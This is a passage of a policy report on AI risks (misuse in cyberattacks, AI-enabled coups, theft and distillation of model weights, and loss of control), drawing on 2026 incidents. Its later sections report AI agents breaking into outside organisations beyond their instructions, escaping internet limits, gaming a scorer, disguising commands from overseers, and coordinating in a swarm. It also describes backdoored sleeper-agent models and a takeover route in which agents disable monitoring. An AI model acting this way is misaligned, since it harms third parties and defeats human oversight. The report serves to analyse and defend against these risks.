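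OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more often. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would probably differ, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and runs separate classifiers. Still, a government that tests safeguards should measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, not just the refusal rate.

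By late 2026 attackers were using more automation in real attacks. In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system of AI agents that found and exploited software flaws without a person at each stage. Realitatea's *Google* (2026) adds that the system's targets included French media and education websites, and that the Russian-language notes in its files do not prove that the Russian state directed the operation. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

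The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contains 27 published reports of AI-assisted attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack with some independence in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention, because the database includes only attacks that people noticed and published. Only 57 of its 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. But company investigations, government tests and public reports all show AI moving from advising attackers to carrying out parts of attacks itself, and it is hard to attribute all of that change to publicity.

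The attacks described here show that the early steps in the chain have become easier, which makes defences more important. They don't establish a probability of catastrophe, and they fall far short of the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that MIT's panel had in mind. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider in which the intruder planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes. No ministry can convene a crisis meeting that quickly, so the defences that matter against such an attack are those already in place when it starts. AISI recommends two of these, prompt software updates and strict limits on who can reach which system. A government can also rehearse the slower decisions that follow an attack, and FAS suggests adding attacks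 by AI agents to existing national cyber exercises.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on the "lone wolf virus terrorist", an individual who wants to start a pandemic, and neglect states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a developer that tests its model only for help with viruses learns little about whether it could help with chemical weapons. Some companies publish results from pandemic tests but not from equivalent tests for chemicals or explosives. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who explores a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that safety systems built to detect only the worst case would miss the warning.

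Defenders of the present focus can reasonably reply that a contagious virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches, whereas a chemical weapon mostly harms those near it. Suppose a chemical attack that kills 100 people has a 5% chance of happening each year, and an engineered pandemic that kills a million has a 0.01% chance. On average, the chemical attack would kill five people a year and the pandemic 100, although the pandemic is 500 times less likely. These numbers are invented, but the pandemic has the higher expected death toll under a wide range of others. States also have their own scientists, so AI probably adds less to what they can do, and the threat of retaliation may restrain them more than it restrains a lone fanatic.

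The reply justifies giving pandemics the most attention better than it justifies giving chemical weapons so little. A developer that already tests for biological dangers could add chemical tests at a modest cost, which even a small expected loss can justify. The biology trial also gives little support to the idea of AI guiding a novice all the way to a virus. A trained person or an organised group has more of what the novices lacked.

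In cyberspace, the critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. In October 2026, an attack on more than 700 French businesses caused fires, shut down cooling systems and spoiled food. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that the attack has been attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, though nobody has proved that AI was used in the attack itself.

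Individuals and small groups still matter. According to CyberScoop, the operations that Anthropic disrupted included Chinese undergraduates producing tools for break-ins, and the company concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic cautioned that it had picked its most notable cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", according to WDBO. The cases therefore can't show how often each kind of attacker uses AI.

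Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which companies and intelligence agencies pool what they know. A company can see a suspicious series of requests to its model without knowing who is behind them, while an agency already watching that person may be unaware of the requests. Only a government can grant the security clearances that such a partnership needs.

### Rogue developers and AI-enabled coups

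Most of these measures depend on the developer to check customers, watch for abuse and close accounts. A government facing a rogue developer loses that help and has to find out what is happening inside a company that may be hiding it.

The simpler case is a company that builds or releases a dangerous model in defiance of its limits. Hersman and Nelson complain that major laboratories have already retreated from safety commitments, which is a reason to doubt promises that nobody enforces. OpenAI did show some restraint with Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and a more reckless company could have reached the same capability without telling anyone.

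*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how the leaders of an AI company, an army or the government could use AI to seize power over a country. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and it can fail if soldiers refuse to fire or officials leak the plan. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, the plotters would need far fewer people and this safeguard would weaken.

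Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to seizing power with AI. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. An insider at a developer could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the armed forces might then adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them for strategy, weapons development or hacking before anyone else had a comparable defence.

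The case rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and armies still consist mainly of people. Some parts of the case have indirect support. In the espionage campaign of 2025, a few operators used AI for most of the routine work of a covert operation. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Responding to a date is very different from maintaining a secret loyalty in an army's systems, but the experiment suggests that ordinary testing could miss such a loyalty. The 18% that MIT's panel gave to catastrophe from power centralization also covers the lawful concentration of wealth and influence, so it does not show how likely a coup is.

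The more people plotters replaced with AI, the fewer they would have left to check that the AI was doing what they wanted. That might deter careful plotters, but any who went ahead could lose power to the AI.

Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest tool for these cases. It works best when several employees know something is wrong, so it will lose value if AI takes over the engineering and fewer people are left to notice. Inspectors with a legal right to see training records and logs of internal use can investigate without waiting for an employee to raise concerns. Auditors can search a model for hidden loyalties, but the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues suggests they should examine how the company trained the model as well as how it behaves in tests.

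All three tools fail if the people who run them answer only to the person planning the coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislatures as well as executives to have technical expertise. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no single person to command enough military AI to take power. Some of these measures limit the government, so a ministry that ranks its own spending has a reason to put them last.

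### What open-weight release takes away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government loses most of its influence over access and safeguards. Anthropic could not have caught the Chinese group if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. The system Google described in November 2026 combined commercial models with locally run ones, according to Realitatea. The companies behind the commercial models could cut off the hackers' access to them, but nobody could cut off access to the local copies.

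Publishing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to measure. Anthropic studied how hackers use AI by examining 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. No developer can compile such a list for a model that people run on their own computers. *AI Hacking Incidents* does not name the model involved in 170 of its 289 cases, so officials have little evidence of how much open-weight models contribute to hacking.

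Open-weight models may still be less useful to attackers than the best closed ones. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the strongest foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one. Frenos did not name the models or show that any of them could carry out an attack without human direction, so the gap is at best a rough indication of their usefulness to attackers. In this test, the models that their developers protect most also gave the most help.

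If the gap is real, it gives governments some time. FAS recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while helping defenders to use AI. Limiting access to Astra's cyber functions is consistent with that advice. The head start ends when someone publishes or steals an equally capable model.

A government's best opportunity to act is therefore before a model is published. It could require developers to test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and to delay releasing any that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons. This would hurt researchers and defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators, who relied on open-weight models. It would also bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. The strongest open-weight model in Frenos's test came from outside the United States, so an American rule might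 not have applied to it.

After a model's release, a government can still control materials, pursue the people who misuse the model and protect their targets. A country with no frontier developers is in much the same position from the start, so it has good reason to spend most of its misuse budget on those measures.

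## Theft of AI systems: the evidence and what government can change

Someone who steals a model's weights can get around the developer's customer checks and limits on dangerous functions, just as anyone could if the weights were published. How much a government should spend on preventing theft depends largely on how well developers guard their weights now and how soon rivals could build an equally capable model without stealing.

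### Who would steal a model, and why

Avoiding the cost of training a model is an incentive to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the design of its network, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights.

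American export controls on advanced chips add a motive for theft, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to train their own models. IAPS (2025), an AI policy institute, predicted that foreign actors would increasingly target private AI companies as the controls took effect. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes how Chinese developers could get round the controls by stealing a large American model and distilling it into smaller ones that need fewer chips. The article treats unreleased models as the main target because they are more advanced than anything on sale.

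The chip shortage also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* covers leaked remarks from July 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. A stolen model would spare him the training, but he would still need many chips to serve millions of customers. An intelligence agency would need far fewer to use the model against a few hundred targets.

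*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn's 2026 testimony to a US commission, describes China's motives for stealing AI as mixed. China blocks American AI services and, at the time, had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn suggests that it may fear relying on a supplier who could cut it off in a crisis or hide triggers in a model. Chinese companies also compete mainly on price and reach, which doesn't require the best model. But Lohn thinks the incentive to steal is growing, because leading models now give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, so a foreign government would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. Developers of such models also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which may attract thieves as much as the model weights do.

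Other states have similar reasons. The experts FAS convened in July 2025 worried about groups that could never train a frontier model but could turn a stolen one into a weapon.

### Intrusion, insiders and distillation

An outside attacker can break into the developer's network or a supplier's. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), the head of the non-profit Palisade Research, who had worked on security at Anthropic, said that Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter through less secure companies in the supply chain, although the US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft. Lapsus$, a loose group with no state behind it, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip company Nvidia after getting in by deceiving people.

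An intruder who reaches the weights can take the complete model, but frontier models take up terabytes, so a slow connection would delay the theft. RAND recommends physically limiting the speed of connections between the weights and the outside world. If a two-terabyte model could leave the building only through a connection of one megabit per second, copying it would take about six months, which would give the developer time to detect the theft.

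An insider may already have access to the weights, or can help someone else get it. An engineer who changes employer can also take the architecture and a good deal of training know-how without copying a file. The Cipher Brief mentions a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, and Lohn describes Chinese programmes that tempt or coerce researchers into moving to China. Know-how improves every model a rival trains afterwards, though it doesn't give the rival a finished model.

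Distillation requires no break-in, only accounts through which to ask the model an enormous number of questions.

| Route | What the thief gains | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | The complete model, if the intruder reaches the weights | Isolated storage, slow outgoing connections, tests by skilled attackers |
| Insiders | The weights, or design secrets and training know-how | Vetting, monitoring, fewer people with access |
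| Distillation | A weaker imitation | Detecting false accounts, limits on heavy use |

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND defined five levels of security according to the strongest attacker that each should withstand. The Palisade talk explained them in plain terms:

1. individuals who attack more or less at random;
2. opportunistic criminals, such as those who spread ransomware;
3. skilled and fairly well-funded groups without state backing, such as Lapsus$;
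4. states that make a moderate effort, including powerful ones with higher priorities elsewhere;
5. a leading state that badly wants the weights.

The speaker guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3 in February 2024. That year, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. It also listed urgent steps, most of which developers could take within about a year if they made them a priority. These steps included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to attack those systems as a real adversary would.

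Developers have had more than two years to act on this advice, but later assessments still describe weak security. The experts at FAS's meeting thought that many developers' security was closer to that of a university or a start-up than to that of a company guarding national secrets, and that a break-in could go unnoticed for a long time. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that an investigation by the company Gladstone AI found weaknesses at every stage of development. The investigation described how hackers could reconstruct the architecture of a small model by measuring how much power its hardware used.

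OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). This adds some evidence about the risk of theft, though it doesn't prove that the agents could have copied the weights. They also began inside the company, whereas a foreign hacker would first have to get in. But an insider, or a hacker with one employee's password, would begin from a similar position.

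Publishing defences in detail would help attackers, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence what security level each has reached. A government that wants to know has to send people to inspect the defences.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model (Defense One, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might have looked like an ordinary busy customer. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

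On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He named no companies and imposed no penalties, but promised to share information with developers and to explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify those responsible and would let the president block their property. The president could also choose not to block it, which would leave the government room to bargain if the companies agreed to stop.

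The dispute grew in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the leading American ones. Kratsios and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had already read the April memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Both accounts could be partly right. Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. The public evidence consists of disclosures by the companies that made the complaints, according to Just Security, and those companies compete with the accused.

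Distillation differs from theft of weights, even when it breaks a developer's rules, because the distiller has to train its own model on its own chips. Kratsios conceded in the memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. The original developer can also close the distiller's accounts and deny it access to the next model. Lohn adds that distillation may be legal, since it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover it.

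Like the theft of weights, distillation could spread a dangerous ability. Kratsios warned that distillers can leave out the original model's safeguards, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association. But the remedies hardly overlap. Armed guards at a data centre won't stop a customer from distilling a model through 24,000 accounts. Better detection of false accounts might, but it won't stop a spy on the staff from stealing the weights. A government that puts both under "theft" could spend its whole budget on preventing distillation and leave the weights as exposed as before.

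### How likely is theft of a frontier model?

Few sources give an explicit probability for the theft of a frontier model's weights, and MIT's panel didn't estimate one. Arnold's article gives no number either, but it reports Gladstone AI's judgement that Chinese intelligence operations probably already provide access to vital intellectual property, including weights. "Probably" implies a chance of more than half. But access doesn't establish that anyone has copied a particular model, and Arnold doesn't set out the evidence for the judgement.

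The historical record is also thin. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither report shows that a state can break into a well-guarded facility.

The lack of confirmed thefts since then is only weakly reassuring. The Palisade talk argued that most attacks by states never become public, because leaked lists of American intelligence targets include many that nobody had disclosed. Suppose that a frontier model has a 10% chance of being stolen each year, and that one theft in five becomes public. There would then be a 94% chance that no theft became public in three years. With no risk of theft, that chance would be 100%, so three years without a known theft is little evidence against a 10% annual risk.

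Governments therefore can't rank theft by a single estimate of its expected loss. They can still work backwards from the price of a security measure. In an invented example, a security programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a theft that would do $50 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of theft without it is above 4%. Ministers may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 4% than to estimate it exactly. They should also try a wide range of probabilities, and distrust any ranking that depends on a particular one. The damage figure needs similar care, since much of the damage would come from later misuse or loss of control.

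### Does theft deserve priority because it removes options?

Supporters of giving priority to theft argue that it removes choices a government would otherwise have, because nobody can recall a stolen copy or keep its safeguards in place. Palisade's researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. One supporter also expected thieves to be less careful with a model than the average developer, because an organisation that steals one under competitive pressure is unlikely to keep expensive precautions that slow it down.

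A theft could also end a lead that gives a cautious country time to manage the risks of AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that a longer American lead over China would provide that time and give the United States more influence in negotiations. Measures to protect an AI system from theft must also be in place before it is stolen, whereas a government that improves its hospitals' backup power after one attack still benefits in the next.

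The options may expire anyway, which weakens this argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones. If anyone can download an equally capable model four months after a theft, the theft ended control only four months early.

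Four months can help defenders a lot, depending on how they use the time. Anthropic has given selected defenders early access to its cyber model through Project Glasswing, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Lohn warns that installing the repairs is harder than writing them, because some systems can't easily be restarted and updates occasionally crash the computers they are meant to protect. A few months may therefore be enough time to repair a web browser but far too little to repair the systems in a power station.

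A thief may also gain more than the lag suggests. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release. A thief who copies it on the first day of internal use has it seven months before open models catch up. An open model with the same average ability may also be worse at the particular skill that makes the stolen one dangerous. And if rivals keep up partly by distilling American models, better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag.

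Even with these replies, the argument holds only in part. Theft causes a loss of control over the technology that open publication would cause later, so protecting weights is worth most when governments also have some influence over what developers publish. If equally dangerous models appear online every few months, a government that spends heavily on security gains only short delays.

Heavy security has drawbacks. The Palisade speaker guessed that level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that paid this would fall behind competitors that didn't. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but fears that governments will respond by placing frontier AI under intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, who could entrench their own power. RAND's advice to give fewer people access to the weights carries the same risk on a smaller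 scale, because it leaves fewer employees who might notice that someone had trained a secret loyalty into a model.

Governments can avoid some of this conflict by letting people examine a model without letting them copy it. RAND recommends interfaces that let people use a model but not extract its weights. Auditors, legislators' experts and rival agencies could all work through such an interface, so tighter custody need not mean less oversight. The interface would not reduce the cost of tighter custody, though, which is a good reason to demand level 5 only for models whose theft would be very dangerous and to expect the cheaper steps from every frontier developer now.

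### What governments could do

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and then compares four roles for the US government.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
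| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, since nobody has tried most of these regimes on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues think only mandatory standards have much chance of preventing theft by a hostile state, because a voluntary scheme that asks for too much will lose its members. They think the choice of regime should depend on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become.

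Some voluntary measures are cheap enough to adopt in any case. Intelligence agencies can tell developers which foreign groups are targeting them and how. Developers could also warn one another, but Just Security reports that they have shared little about distillation for fear of antitrust law. In 2014 the US authorities assured companies in a statement that they could share information about cyber threats, and a similar statement for AI would cost almost nothing. Government staff would still have to receive the warnings and pass them on, and Lohn describes CISA, the main US agency for this, as short of staff after layoffs.

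*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes practice attacks on AI companies' systems by teams from the intelligence agencies, along with voluntary technical standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The paper is about secret tampering with models, but an attacker who can reach a model to alter it may well be able to copy it. The practice attacks would also provide some of the missing evidence about how likely theft is. If a government team reached the weights at four companies out of five, ministers could judge the risk much better than they could from an expert's opinion that theft is probable.

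Lohn would go further and require specific protections by law. The law could cover only companies with very large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue. California uses these tests, and they spare firms that couldn't afford the protections. He suggests that if Congress won't act, CISA might be able to issue binding directives to AI companies, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. Congress could also make good security a condition of public help with energy, finance or construction. Arnold wants a tiered system in which low-risk models face no new rules, while the most dangerous require government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances and official secrecy. His top tier would be the hardest for spies to penetrate, but it is also the arrangement Leicht has most reason to fear.

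Proposals from November 2026 continue to move toward mandatory requirements, although an executive order in June had ruled out compulsory licensing. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for official hazard levels, each with required safeguards, and for independent examiners inside the companies, like those who supervise large banks and nuclear plants. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Theft can give others access to models that pose these hazards, so the plan would help against theft only if the required safeguards include protecting the model weights.

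Most governments have no frontier developer to protect and can do little to prevent theft unless they host data centres. The Cipher Brief describes American proposals that would have required companies to secure the models they store or train overseas. A host government could impose the same requirement and vet data centre staff.

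## Loss of control: the evidence and what government can change

Protecting a model's weights from thieves doesn't ensure that the developer can control the model. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. These incidents are the best evidence so far about loss of control, but the damage was tiny compared with the disasters that planners have in mind. Governments have to judge whether the incidents were small versions of those disasters.

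### Degrees of losing control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* to find out what people mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They compared these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

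| Degree | Severity | Can people contain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Yes, at little or no cost | A coding system deletes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Above that, but short of a permanent catastrophe for humanity | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
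| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible | No | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a blackout caused by an AI system could count as a national-level event at a tenth of the cost. A small country would presumably need to set both thresholds lower.

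Even the least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, and four end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues conclude that smaller events shouldn't count as loss of control, though some may be early signs of it. That leaves a gap in the planning literature. If incidents get worse gradually, the first real emergency might cost $5 billion, and none of the 12 scenarios describes one of that size.

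Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their scale can't distinguish how much damage an event does from how hard it is to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices. If such a swarm did $10 million of damage a year, it would cost as little as a deviation but be much harder to end. A government should rate persistence separately, because more harmful versions of a problem have time to develop while it persists.

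### The incidents of 2026

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in May, and one of them reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' improvised message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

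About 1,200 agents used it over the following days, and about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated with two colleagues from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents were working on 898 hacking problems, and 93% of the problems they discussed were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. They quickly found a way to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept the cheated answers. But OpenAI's scorer didn't perform the check they were trying to get past, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

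The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

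OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic security check removed it. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found all three in July, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything.

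The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that releasing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic hopes that more advanced models respond better but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

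The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American adds that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents hadn't broken out of anything. In one case an agent tried to get code accepted into somebody else's software, and the software's maintainer rejected it.

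Meta and Google disclosed similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. According to a news report linked by Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, so the three cases are not independent evidence of how often developers lose control.

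AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of its own. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, largely because AISI provided internet access and included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins among all the runs in which Claude could have obtained access. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the testers told the agents to hack something and switched off safeguards that normally come with the product.

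### Early form of the disaster, or badly run tests?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the test rather than in the models' goals. It had asked the models to break into a target and told them that the setting was simulated, and it found no run in which a model pursued its own goal. If that is right, better test facilities would prevent most such incidents. The modest damage is consistent with Anthropic's view. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about detecting it.

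OpenAI's case fits much less well. The company had cut off its agents' internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get back online. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company saw this as a failure of alignment as much as security. During training, some models had received rewards after getting round the limits of their environment, which may have taught them to do it again. A sealed test facility would have protected Hugging Face without removing that tendency from the model.

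Even in the other cases, the configuration error explains how the models reached the internet but not everything they did there. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 went further to release its software than it ideally should have. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls AISI's incident "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits because a genie can cause a disaster by granting a wish too literally, even if it has no goals of its own.

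Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. This time, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, some gave up their own tasks to help the others, and some looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

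Her percentage is an impression, and the remaining steps could be much harder than those already taken. A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and found communication and concealment useful. Which explanation is right matters for containment, though it might not matter to the victim of an attack. An agent that only seeks a high score has no reason to continue after the test ends, while one with a lasting goal does.

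Bad test design is a good explanation for most of what happened at Anthropic, Meta and AISI. The OpenAI incident is better evidence of a developing danger, because the agents overcame a barrier, organised themselves and resumed after an interruption. Counting all the cases as equal warnings would overestimate the risk, but the OpenAI incident is the most important of them and shouldn't be dismissed as a configuration error.

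### What the worst case would still require

Cotra describes a route from an incident like OpenAI's to a takeover. Agents would set up a rogue deployment, copies that run inside the company without its knowledge, and would disable the systems meant to find them. They would bring newer models into the group as the company handed more of its work to AI. Eventually, governments and armed forces would depend on systems that the group controlled. In late August 2026, she expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

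The agents would need a goal that outlasts their task. OpenAI found that some agents had drifted from their own problems and begun gathering access and information for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm". This is weak evidence of such a goal, because the group's projects still mostly served to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of such a goal in its models.

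They would also have to hide from people. OpenAI's agents learned to disguise some of their commands in the records, and Greenblatt and his colleagues found such disguises in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. The ones they found were easy to notice, and the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the agents had concentrated on fooling an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to fool investigators. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it can't rule out more successful tampering later.

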